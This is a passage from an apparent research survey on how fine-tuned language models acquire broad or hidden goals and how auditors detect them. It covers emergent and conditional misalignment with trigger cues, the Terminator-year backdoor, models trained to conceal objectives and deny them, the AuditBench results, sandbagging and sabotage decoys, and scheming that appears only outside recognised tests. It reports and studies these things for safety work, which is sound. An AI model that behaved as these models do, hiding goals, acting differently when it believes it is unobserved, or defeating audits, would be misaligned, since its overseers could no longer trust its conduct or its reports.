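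They also saved copies of each model during fine-tuning. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93% of its skill at writing insecure code by step 8 of 40, with no significant misalignment until later. In five of the seven runs with emergent misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill. This suggests that a model can first learn something close to the narrow reading and then move to the broad one on the same training data. However, the early copies may not be entirely free of misalignment, since under adversarial prompts the early copy of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained model.

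Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule but found no strong case of a run that fitted the training data equally well and was better aligned. This is compatible with the result on early stopping, since a model stopped early has usually learned a little less of its task.

The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the starting model. Zhang and colleagues successfully used a model's activations on particular questions before narrow fine-tuning to predict how misaligned its answers to those questions would be afterward. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports a more extreme dependence among copies of a model saved at different points in its original training. Fine-tuning on the same insecure-code data made some copies more misaligned and others slightly safer. A test of one fine-tuned model is therefore weak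 evidence of what the same dataset would do to another.

### Old bird names

The broad reading need not be malicious. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025) fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species (abstract reprinted in Schneier, 2026, *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations*). The narrow reading is "use old names for birds", but the model behaved as if it were living in the 19th century and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

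That reading fits the data, since a 19th-century writer would have used those names. But a tester would have to think of asking about inventions. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) count the result among the unexpected side effects of training and measure how well people foresee such effects. Machine-learning researchers read 64 datasets and tried to predict a behaviour that each one induced. They were right in 63% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A frontier language model was right in 86%. If wrong answers came only from random guesses, which are right half the time, the researchers predicted the behaviour without guessing in about 26% of trials and the model in about 72%.

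These datasets came from an automated search for side effects that are hard to foresee, so the figures don't describe ordinary training data. But the problem also occurs in practice. Ye and colleagues cite a dataset of business skills that made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 less honest, an effect discovered only after the model's release.

How far a known persona will spread may be easier to predict. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compares how often fine-tuned models show a persona in the subject they trained on (p_in) and in other subjects (p_out). Across five models, the rates fell roughly on a line of the form

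Φ⁻¹(p_out) = a + b Φ⁻¹(p_in),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The accuracy of the predictions varied between models and subjects. The relationship also requires a tester to know which persona to measure.

Another experiment in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* shows that a model's reading of its training data can include a condition under which its goals change. The researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second *Terminator* film. When told that the year was 1984, the model adopted the malevolent goals of the Terminator in the first film.

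### Good conduct until a cue appears

Dubiński and colleagues studied three remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing good data with the bad, training on good data afterwards, and adding prompts that explain the bad behaviour. All three worked on the standard questions, so developers might think they had repaired the model. But the misalignment often returned when a question resembled the training data. They call this *conditional misalignment*.

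The table gives their main results for the first two remedies and for the educational dataset. The "chat answers" are helpful, harmless and honest replies written by GPT-4.1.

| Training | Model | Misaligned without a cue | Misaligned with a cue | Cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes without fish | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4%, 4.3% and 8.7% on three questions | A maritime or seafood setting |
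| 20% insecure code, 80% chat answers | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | An instruction to write the answer as a Python string |
| 20% insecure code, 80% chat answers | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% | Same instruction |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 chat answers | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.41% | Same instruction |
| Insecure code for educational purposes | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% | A note that the answer is for a class |
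| Insecure code for educational purposes | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.3% | Same note |

The misalignment that returned was as broad as before. With the coding cue, models gave harmful advice and endorsed extreme views on subjects unrelated to code. Other cues also worked, such as presenting the question as part of a web application or mentioning that the user was a Python programmer. Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern in DeepSeek-V3.1 with both insecure code and bad security advice. For the security advice, the cue was a request to explain things to a complete beginner.

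The near-optimal set can explain the result for mixed data. A model that is misaligned everywhere would do badly on the chat answers, so adding them removes that reading from the set. "Be misaligned when the conversation looks like coding" and the narrow reading "write insecure code" both still fit every example, so the added data don't distinguish between them.

Corrective training worked much better than mixing. A rate of 0.41% is about ten misaligned answers out of 2,400, with 800 answers from each of three fine-tuned models. That is still above the original model's rate of zero, but most of the eight questions produced no misaligned answers. A developer who tested only the standard questions would have seen almost nothing wrong.

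The educational result changes how to interpret the original control. The control holds up well for GPT-4o, which showed very little misalignment even with the cues. For GPT-4.1, a legitimate request seems to have confined the broad reading to class-like settings rather than prevented it. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero misalignment with the same cue, so the note about a class doesn't cause misalignment by itself.

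### Prompts that explain the behaviour

The third remedy is *inoculation prompting*. During training, developers add a system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of the conversation) that asks for the unwanted behaviour or makes it seem normal. They hope the model will link the behaviour to that prompt and behave well when the prompt is removed.

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a prompt that called the model a malicious, evil assistant. The resulting models behaved well with no system prompt but became misaligned under benign ones, such as an instruction to be direct and honest. Neither the original GPT-4.1 nor a version trained on secure code did this.

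In another test, the researchers trained models on 3,000 ordinary examples mixed with 90 individually harmless facts that match Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. The 90 facts all used one unusual answer format. When asked for a name in that format, models trained without inoculation claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. Of ten models trained with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", four never made the claim and three made it at most 1% of the time. Using the same prompt again at test time raised the rate to nearly 100%.

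Prompts with the opposite meaning also brought the persona back, including one that told the model never to adopt unexpected characters. The prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" produced rates from 0% to 90%, depending on the random seed. It had also raised the rate from 31% to 69% in models without inoculation, so part of its effect may be unrelated to inoculation. After training with a more specific inoculation prompt, only that prompt and paraphrases of it brought the persona back.

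Anthropic uses inoculation in its reinforcement learning, and MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that it cut emergent misalignment there by 75 to 90%. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that inoculation works better in reinforcement learning partly because the model trains on its own outputs and reasons before answering. They tested both ideas with models trained to give wrong answers to trivia questions. When they repeated the inoculation prompt at test time, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if it had trained on its own answers and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 18.4% after ordinary training and 3.1% when the training data included reasoning. These experiments only approximate reinforcement learning, which the researchers did not test.

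### What a passed test can rule out

Suppose a tester wants to know whether the GPT-4o model trained on 20% insecure code is well behaved everywhere or misaligned in coding contexts. Either kind of model almost always gives acceptable answers to the standard questions, so even hundreds of answers barely help the tester tell which kind this is. Ordinary CoinRun levels are uninformative for the same reason.

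With the coding cue, a conditionally misaligned model gives an acceptable answer with probability 0.777. Twenty in a row would have a probability of

0.777^20 ≈ 0.006,

so they would favour good behaviour by about 155 to 1. This treats the answers as independent, which exaggerates the strength of the evidence if some questions rarely produce misaligned answers. After the corrective training, where the rate was 0.41%, the tester would need about 730 answers for a 95% chance of seeing even one misaligned answer, despite knowing the right cue.

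A tester usually won't know the cue. Dubiński and colleagues think practitioners who haven't seen the bad training data are unlikely to guess it, and that searching every possible one may be impractical. A tester with access to the training data can copy its subjects and formats into the test questions. This would have exposed the fish recipes and the insecure code. It would have been less reliable for the Hitler persona, since some of the prompts that brought it back shared only a few words with the training prompt.

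The tests should also cover the kind of work the model will do. Dubiński and colleagues cite a result from MacDiarmid and colleagues, who gave misaligned models chat-based safety training. Misalignment disappeared in chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent. Some models also behave well because they recognise a test, but a conditionally misaligned model can behave well without recognising one, because the standard questions lack the cue that triggers its misalignment.

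### Asking the model what it learned

A tester who can't guess the broad reading could ask the model about it. In *Language Models Can Articulate Their Implicit Goals*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on examples of choosing risky options. The data never described this policy, but the model could afterwards report that it takes risks. Other models could describe different policies for different personas, or a policy that applied only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a model trained on insecure code can also state that its code is insecure.

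Such reports might reveal a hidden condition that the standard questions miss. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) tests the accuracy of self-reports by comparing measured harmfulness with self-ratings in 15 versions of GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano. Some had been trained on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, and some had then received corrective training. The rank correlation between harmfulness and self-rating was 0.79.

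The self-ratings were least reliable after the corrective training, when they overstated how much the models had improved. For the trivia models, average harmfulness fell from 0.71 to 0.43 on a 0-to-1 scale, while self-rated harmfulness fell from 0.62 to 0.14. The largest model had mostly recovered. The two smaller ones still averaged about 0.55, compared with 0.67 before, but rated themselves as much less harmful.

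The high self-ratings before the repair also have a simpler possible explanation. A model trained to answer trivia questions incorrectly may also give the wrong answer when asked whether it is good or evil. This explanation doesn't apply to the models trained on insecure code, whose average self-rating rose less, to 0.36.

*Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (Agarwal, 2026) tested a more specific policy. Agarwal trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. He trained one version on corrected recipes and rewarded another for leaving the ingredients out, without stating a rule in either case.

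| Measure | Untrained model | Trained on corrected recipes | Trained with a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishes for which it leaves out all five | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| Average number of the five that it lists as avoided | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Answers naming at least one, when told that it has been trained to avoid some | 65% | 19% | 19% |

Training made the models follow the rule but report it less often. The untrained model almost never avoided all five ingredients, yet it usually named at least one when the question implied that it had been trained to avoid some. A leading question could therefore make a model report a rule it hadn't learned. Testers could detect this by asking the untrained model the same question.

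The model did better when Agarwal asked which ingredients it would use in a given dish. Its answers predicted whether it would leave out each ingredient with 87.8% accuracy, compared with 77.4% for guessing from how often each ingredient is usually left out and 83.8% for the best activation probe. So a model may fail to state its policy but still predict what it will do in a particular case. This result comes from one small model with a trivial policy, and larger models may be better at listing such rules.

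A model may predict its own behaviour accurately without self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, such as whether they would give in to pushback. The models' answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their own behaviour just as accurately. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own answers did. When asked about themselves, the models also understated harmful behaviour. By contrast, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites an earlier study by Binder and colleagues in which models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, even when the other models had been trained on records of that behaviour.

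A general idea of how AI assistants behave can predict common faults, but it can't reveal the goals a tester is looking for, such as a particular model's learned tendency to act as if it were the 19th century. To find such a goal, the tester needs self-reports that change when the model's training changes, as the self-ratings did in Vaugrante and colleagues' study. Developers can also train a model not to confess, which makes its denials weak evidence.

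### Removing a reading during fine-tuning

Casademunt and colleagues introduced *concept ablation fine-tuning* in 2025. It uses the model's activations instead of its answers, so it doesn't need examples that separate the readings. A person inspects directions in the activations, decides which ones represent an unwanted concept, and removes them during fine-tuning. Hilton and colleagues removed features from a CoinRun network in the same way, but in concept ablation fine-tuning the removal affects what the model learns. The later layers receive nothing along a removed direction, so changing the activations along it can't reduce the training loss, and the model has to fit the insecure code in some other way.

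Schreiber and Goldstein report that the method reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in the two models its developers tried, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Mistral-Small-24B, and that it balanced alignment and coding skill better than stopping training early. The reduction is evidence that the removed directions helped the models learn the broad reading. The models may also have had other ways to learn it, since removing CoinRun's buzzsaw feature left the agent with other ways to detect buzzsaws.

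The method takes considerable work because each model needs its own *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks activations down into features people may be able to interpret, and someone has to interpret those features. Schreiber and Goldstein note that nobody has shown whether the method works across the wider range of models they tested. Dubiński and colleagues did not include it among their remedies, so their results don't show whether a cue from the training data would bring the misalignment back after the method is used.

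The person choosing the directions also has to recognise the unwanted reading. Recognising it is easier than inventing it, because a feature for 19th-century text would suggest a test that the bird names alone might not. But the feature has to be visible in the activations, and the person has to see why it matters. With insecure code, a feature related to malice is an obvious one to remove. In the business-skills data that made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest, the relevant feature might have looked like ordinary salesmanship.

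## Blind audits of language models with an implanted objective

Nobody knows for certain which goal a fine-tuned model has learned, so it is hard to measure how often a method finds the right one. To avoid this problem, researchers can run an *auditing game*, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden objective, a second group investigates the model without knowing the objective, and the first group checks the answer. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) proposed such games in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* and ran one with four teams of human investigators.

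### An objective with 52 symptoms

The model in the original auditing game tried to get high scores by exploiting the supposed biases of reward models, which grade a language model's answers during training. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later used the same three stages of training to build a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta.

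In the first stage, the model trained on synthetic documents about 52 biases of reward models. According to these documents, for example, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish, and give lower scores to health advice that tells the user to see a doctor.

In the second stage, the model learned to act on the biases. Marks and colleagues used example responses and then reinforcement learning. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better response in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. They scored each response by how many of the applicable biases it exploited.

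The third stage trained the model to conceal all this. Before this stage, an automated interrogator could get the Llama model to explain its odd habits by referring to reward models. Afterwards, the interrogator almost never succeeded, even with information about the biases.

### Habits or a goal

The second stage of training was ambiguous because a model that had learned a list of habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, would score as well as one that had learned to do whatever reward models rate highly. To distinguish the two, the experimenters left five biases out of this stage. The model had been trained on text describing these biases but had never been rewarded for exploiting them.

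A third possibility is that the model learned to do what the documents describe. The five held-out biases can't rule this out because the documents covered them too. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues therefore also gave the model news articles, one of which revealed a new preference, such as a liking for bullet points. They compared how often the model catered to the preference when the article attributed it to a reward model and when the article attributed it to someone else, such as a mathematician.

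| Bias | "Follow the trained habits" | "Do what the documents describe" | "Do what reward models like" | Llama model after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used in the second stage | Exploits it | Exploits it | Exploits it | Exploited it more |
| Only in the documents | No change | Exploits it | Exploits it | Exploited it more |
| Only in a news article | No change | No change | Exploits it | Small increase, possibly chance |

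In the original model, a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku, the difference in the news-article test grew by 11 percentage points over training. The evidence for a general goal is therefore stronger for the original than for the Llama copy, whose behaviour mostly also fits the middle reading.

The training method also mattered. When Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the model on only the high-scoring responses, rather than using DPO on pairs of better and worse ones, it exploited the trained biases more but the held-out ones less than before. They suspect that their filter missed some examples in which a held-out bias applied and the response ignored it. Ordinary fine-tuning would teach the model to ignore the bias too, but DPO would not, because both responses in a pair usually ignored it.

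### Three teams out of four

Three of the four human teams found the objective. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diff Mining* that not every team succeeded even after tens of hours of researchers' time. With only four teams, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 19% to 99%, and the same people can't repeat the audit once they know the answer.

Automated investigators can repeat an audit as often as necessary. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a language-model agent that could chat with the original model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent identified the implanted objective in 13% of runs, and it often failed because it fixed on an early hypothesis. When another program pooled the findings of many agents, the success rate rose to 42%.

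Four independent runs, each with a 13% chance of success, would include at least one correct answer 43% of the time, and twenty would include one 94% of the time. If the program pooled many more than four runs, either the agents tended to fail in the same way or the pooling step often failed to recognise a correct answer. Anthropic also cautions that the figures may not be representative because it developed the agent on this game.

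According to Anthropic, interpretability tools and *semantic search*, which finds training documents by their meaning rather than their exact words, were key to winning the game. Semantic search is especially powerful here because an investigator who notices that the model adds chocolate to recipes where it doesn't belong can search for documents about chocolate and find one that directly explains the behaviour.

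The main interpretability tool was the sparse autoencoder. It approximates a model's activations h as a weighted sum of directions from a learned dictionary:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m.

The dictionary contains many directions d, but training pushes most of the weights f to zero for any given input, so each direction may stand for one recognisable thing. The directions are initially unlabelled. A person or another model looks at the inputs on which a direction is most active and labels what they have in common (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026). The label can become inaccurate when the data change.

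Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues examined the 20 features in the Llama model that were most active at the marker opening the assistant's turn. One of them was also active wherever the model exploited a bias, for example when it added needless decimal places or recommended a film. The same feature was active on the synthetic documents, which suggests that the model had linked these behaviors to what it had learned about reward models.

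In the original Llama, however, this feature responds mainly to chemistry and technology, and only sometimes to text about AI. An auditor who relied on the usual label might have overlooked it. The researchers recognised its importance because they knew the answer, and they say they are unsure whether it would have helped a team that didn't know it.

Some behavioural tests also worked on the original model. In one, the model wrote the user's next message instead of its own, and 1.2% of samples revealed information about the biases. In another, it continued a third-person text about the assistant, and 11.4% of samples did so. An auditor would need about 250 samples from the first test, or 25 from the second, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one revealing answer. Both tests essentially failed on the Llama copy after the training against confession.

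### Fifty-six models to audit

A single auditing game can show that an audit is possible, but not which tools generally help. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduced a set of 56 models built from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattering every user, inserting weaknesses when writing reward functions, and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

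They implanted every behaviour in two ways:

- *Demonstrations.* The model trained on 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones.
- *Documents.* The model trained on 40,000 synthetic documents about fictional evaluations in which researchers had observed the behaviour.

They then trained each model not to confess its behaviour, again in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used answers that another model had edited to remove any admission. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) used the edited answers too, along with the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. Combining the two implanting methods with the two concealment methods gave four versions of each behaviour.

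In a post about the benchmark, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report that models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts before KTO and about 2% after it. For models trained on demonstrations, the rate fell from about 9% to about 1%.

The investigator is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It can always chat with the model under investigation, and in most configurations it also has one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it lists ten possible hidden behaviours, and an automated judge decides whether any of them is right. The investigator ran 16 times on each model in each of the 13 configurations, for more than 11,000 runs in total.

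| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with scaffolding | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with scaffolding | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with scaffolding | 51.6% |
| Plain chat only | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside any conversation. User sampling makes it write the user's messages, and prefilling forces its answer to begin with chosen words. With scaffolding, a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, runs them all and returns the results to the investigator. Without scaffolding, text completion, user sampling and prefilling were no better than plain chat, so the investigator could not use them well on its own.

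### Success depends on how the behaviour got in

The averages hide a large difference between models trained on documents and models trained on demonstrations. *White-box* tools, which read or change a model's activations, also depended heavily on the training:

| Behaviour implanted by | Trained against confession with | Text completion, with scaffolding | Average of white-box tools, compared with plain chat |
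|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | 86.6% | 6.7 points better |
| Documents | KTO | 82.6% | 3.5 points worse |
| Demonstrations | SFT | About 31% for both groups | Less than 1 point different |
| Demonstrations | KTO | About 31% for both groups | 3.8 points worse |

The 31% follows from the overall figure of 58.0%, since the four groups are the same size. The hardest group was the models trained on demonstrations and then with KTO. On these models, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve tools did worse than plain chat.

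Text completion suits models trained on documents because they learned about the behaviour by predicting raw text, so they can reproduce something like their training data when they continue a document. Much of the tool's lead may therefore come from how the researchers implanted half of the behaviours, and nobody knows which kind of training best resembles the way real problems arise.

The white-box average includes steering towards honesty, which hurt performance almost everywhere. On the easiest group, the other four white-box tools averaged about 51%, compared with 40.2% for plain chat. One of the best was the *activation oracle*, which *Activation Oracles* (2025) defines as a language model trained to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's activations.

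Interpretability made a clear difference for one behaviour, scepticism towards AI regulation. On the easiest version, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with plain chat. This rose to 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, because active features related to AI governance prompted the investigator to ask about policy, and to 14 with an activation oracle. With the scaffolded versions of prefilling and text completion, it succeeded in 15 runs without access to the activations.

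Dubiński and colleagues noted that a tester can rarely guess the cue that triggers a hidden behaviour, and user sampling helped with this problem. One AuditBench model gives uniformly positive feedback, but only to researchers from Anthropic. When made to write users' messages, it wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which supplied the cue. None of the white-box tools helped, but with user sampling the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the version trained on documents and in 14 of 16 on the version trained on demonstrations (both with SFT).

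### Good evidence, wrong conclusion

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues also examined each tool's output without an investigator. Several tools that produced good evidence in this test did little to raise the investigator's success rate. They call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and give three explanations for it.

The simplest explanation is that the investigator didn't use the tools enough. In two thirds of the runs where plain text completion was available, the investigator never used it. When it could prefill the model's response, it often supplied opening words that the model would probably have chosen anyway.

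Poor evidence also displaced more useful investigation. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, and investigators who read its summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those with plain chat. They found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for plain chat, but found concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60. Models steered towards honesty admitted to faults they didn't have, which led the investigator to pursue false leads.

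The third explanation matters most for finding an unknown goal, because it is much easier to check whether evidence fits a known answer than to think of the answer. For example, one model cheats on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, which someone who knows the secret would recognise at once. The investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. In another case, Petri's summaries plainly described a model that grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but the investigator called it sycophancy.

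In one of the tests of tool output, the judge was told the true behaviour and asked whether the output pointed towards it. Mini and colleagues had the same advantage when they searched for cheese channels. The investigator in AuditBench is also a small model, and Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents improve.

### Ten guesses and an automated judge

The scoring rule is generous. An investigator that always included flattery, deference and self-promotion among its ten guesses would be right about 12 of the 56 models (21%) without asking them anything. Much of the 35.5% for plain chat could come from behaviours that are easy to guess, although flattery and self-promotion are also easy to observe.

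Allowing ten guesses also gives the judge more chances to accept a wrong one. If the judge wrongly accepted 1% of incorrect guesses, an investigator with ten incorrect guesses would still win about 10% of the time. The judge seems to make some fine distinctions, since it rejected "sycophancy" as a match for growing enthusiasm.

These problems affect all tools, so they distort comparisons between tools less than they distort the absolute rates. But a difference of a few points is still weak evidence that one tool is better than another, because the thousands of runs cover only 14 behaviours, and a different selection of behaviours might reverse the order. The researchers also refined their tools on 12 of the 56 models and kept those 12 in the results.

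Most importantly, wrong guesses carry no penalty. In a real audit, somebody would have to follow up all ten guesses, and the model might have no hidden behaviour. Two other audits included harmless models, so false alarms counted as errors. The UK AI Security Institute and its collaborators gave auditors two models that deliberately underperformed on some tests and three harmless decoys. Kocher and colleagues report that the auditors, who also had to say which tests were affected, classified only one of the five models correctly. In a blind audit at Anthropic, a human auditor and an automated agent had to identify three saboteurs among five models. The saboteurs deleted data or broke code but had not been trained to conceal this, so the audit tested only whether the auditors could catch models that made no attempt to hide.

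### Training a model to report on itself

*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has since slightly changed the ranking on AuditBench. The team fine-tuned many copies of a base model, giving each a known behaviour. They then trained one small set of extra weights, the adapter, that makes every copy describe its own behaviour when asked. An auditor can add the adapter to a new fine-tuned copy and ask it about its behaviour.

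With this tool, the AuditBench investigator succeeded in 59% of runs. Shenoy and colleagues give 53% for the next-best tool, but the current AuditBench figure for text completion is 58.0%, so the lead is negligible. Training a model not to confess its hidden behaviour doesn't remove the information, since 50 of the 56 models described theirs correctly at least once with the adapter.

Developing the adapter takes a lot of resources, since the version used here drew on about 600 models with implanted behaviours, but applying it afterwards takes few. It also often produces false reports of behaviours like those it was trained to report. It reported some kind of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of its answers about the two underperforming models from the UK game, but also in 15.8% of its answers about comparable models without that behaviour.

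Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on the Llama version of the reward-model exploiter. Across 100 questions, the model's answers revealed 16 of its 52 biases, compared with 2 without the adapter. None of the answers mentioned trying to please reward models. An auditor would have had a list of odd habits, which is as consistent with the goal of following the trained habits as with the actual objective. Each model used to train the adapter had only one behaviour to report, which may be why the adapter didn't elicit the common cause of many behaviours.

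### Reading activations in plain English

*Natural language autoencoders* describe activations in sentences. One network turns an activation into a short text, and a second reconstructs the activation from that text alone. Both are trained to make the reconstruction match the original as closely as possible, so the text has to carry information about the activation. Developers already use the method in audits before release. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) mentions cases in which Claude Opus 4.8 appeared to reason about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's answer referred to one.

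An auditor often receives a fine-tuned copy of the model the autoencoder was trained for. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this case on twelve copies, each trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The autoencoder's descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of positions, so the method can detect something introduced only by fine-tuning.

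The test most relevant to identifying goals comes from Bazzani and Mossing. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the mark to see whether its answer changed. A judge then had to decide, from a description of the model's activations, whether the mark had caused the error.

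Better autoencoders improved the results on most other tests but not on this one, and longer training stopped helping after an early gain. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues, in which several activation-reading methods were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. They suggest that activations may carry little information about what the model would have done otherwise. A claim about a learned goal is largely a claim about what the model would do in other situations, since "move right" and "get the coin" differ only in what the agent would do if the coin were elsewhere.

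The descriptions also contain many false claims. Bazzani and Mossing reduced these by rewarding verifiable statements near the end of training. Activation oracles have a related weakness, which *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls text inversion. An oracle can reconstruct the nearby text from an activation and answer from that, so a correct answer may contain nothing beyond what the auditor could read in the transcript. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that further training on activations from models with a secret can make an oracle unable to detect the concept it should reveal.

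### Comparing a model with its earlier self

*Model diffing* looks for what changed between two versions of a model, usually before and after fine-tuning. Kocher and colleagues do this with the models' outputs alone. For a text x and a possible next token v, they compute

Δᵛ(x) = ℓᵛ_fine-tuned(x) − ℓᵛ_base(x),

where ℓ is the score, or logit, that a model gives the token before converting scores into probabilities. They do this at many positions in ordinary web text, note the tokens whose scores rose most at each position, and list those that appear most often.

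Comparing a model's logits before and after fine-tuning can expose changes too small to notice in its answers. If fine-tuning raises the probability of "cake" from one in a million to one in ten thousand in texts about other subjects, an auditor who reads the answers will hardly ever see the word. The logit difference is still about ln 100, or 4.6, which may be enough to put "cake" near the top of a list of tokens ranked by that difference.

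On models with injected biases, a single pass found tokens related to more than a third of the biases without the auditor knowing what to look for. Kocher and colleagues suggest that this would give an auditor a starting point. Their comparisons used a different benchmark from AuditBench, so the method cannot yet be ranked with those above. It also needs access to the earlier version of the model, which a developer would normally have but an outside auditor might not.

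*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) fine-tunes between 3% and 25% of a model's parameters on a particular behaviour. This brings out the behaviour more in models that already had a hidden tendency towards it than in controls. The tester has to choose the behaviour first, so the method is better for checking a suspected goal than for discovering an unknown one.

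### Implanted behaviours and ambiguous data

Because researchers know the correct answer in these audits, they can measure how reliable the audits are, which few methods for identifying goals allow. But the measurement applies to behaviours that researchers implanted deliberately, and the AuditBench training data described or demonstrated each behaviour thousands of times. In CoinRun, by contrast, no training level showed the agent ignoring a coin to move right.

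AuditBench acknowledges that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and interpretable part of a model, citing *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). This could make implanted behaviours easier to find than a goal learned from ambiguous data. But the AuditBench models were also trained to hide their behaviours. A model that has picked up a proxy goal by accident may do nothing to hide it, and the right question or game level may be enough to reveal it.

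The most successful tools, semantic search and text completion, would also be less useful with ambiguous training data. They helped because the training documents contained the answer. Ambiguous data fit both goals, so an auditor who recovered the data could identify the possible goals but not which one the model learned.

Model diffing may do better here because it measures what the model learned from the data. With the model trained on old bird names, an auditor could check which words became more likely in texts unrelated to birds. Finding only bird names would favour the narrow reading, while finding "telegraph" as well would be evidence for the 19th-century persona. Nobody has reported this test, and its results could be misleading, since Kocher and colleagues also found words that merely reflected the capitalised headings in the training documents.

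An auditing game could address ambiguity directly by using two models that learned different goals from training data consistent with both. The two versions of the reward-model exploiter nearly fit this description. Both were trained on the same documents and the same high-scoring responses, but only the one trained with DPO also exploited the held-out biases. Investigators given both models, but not the list of biases, would have to work out which had learned a general goal and which a set of habits.

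## Anti-scheming training: good conduct, or good conduct when tested?

Outside an auditing game, developers have no known answer to check their findings against, and training against deception makes it unusually hard to tell what a model has learned. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, faced this problem in 2025 when they tried to train models out of *scheming*, or covertly pursuing goals the developers did not intend. Apollo Research points out in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) that a model trained this way may stop scheming or may learn to hide its scheming better, and that these two outcomes can look the same.

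### Training on a written rule

The researchers used deliberative alignment, a method in which the model receives a written specification and learns to cite and apply it in its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it acts. The specification's first rule, which OpenAI reproduces in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), forbids covert actions and strategic deception. Other rules require the model to report violations, refuse if it can't comply, and make no exceptions in unfamiliar situations.

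Researchers trained two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, on a narrow set of environments that offered incentives to break rules secretly. According to the talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, they started from the production versions, which had already gone through ordinary alignment training.

If a model can tell that a training environment is a kind of test, this training fits at least two goals:

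| Situation | "Never act covertly" | "Don't act covertly in a test" |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Open | Open |
| Test that the model recognises | Open | Open |
| Test that the model takes for real use | Open | Covert if it helps |
| Real use | Open | Covert if it helps |

The rule against exceptions describes the intended goal, but training can't reward good conduct in situations that nobody checks. A model could learn to cite the rule and still follow it only when it expects a check. To find out which goal a model learned, a tester needs a test that the model mistakes for real use.

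### Twenty-six evaluations unlike the training

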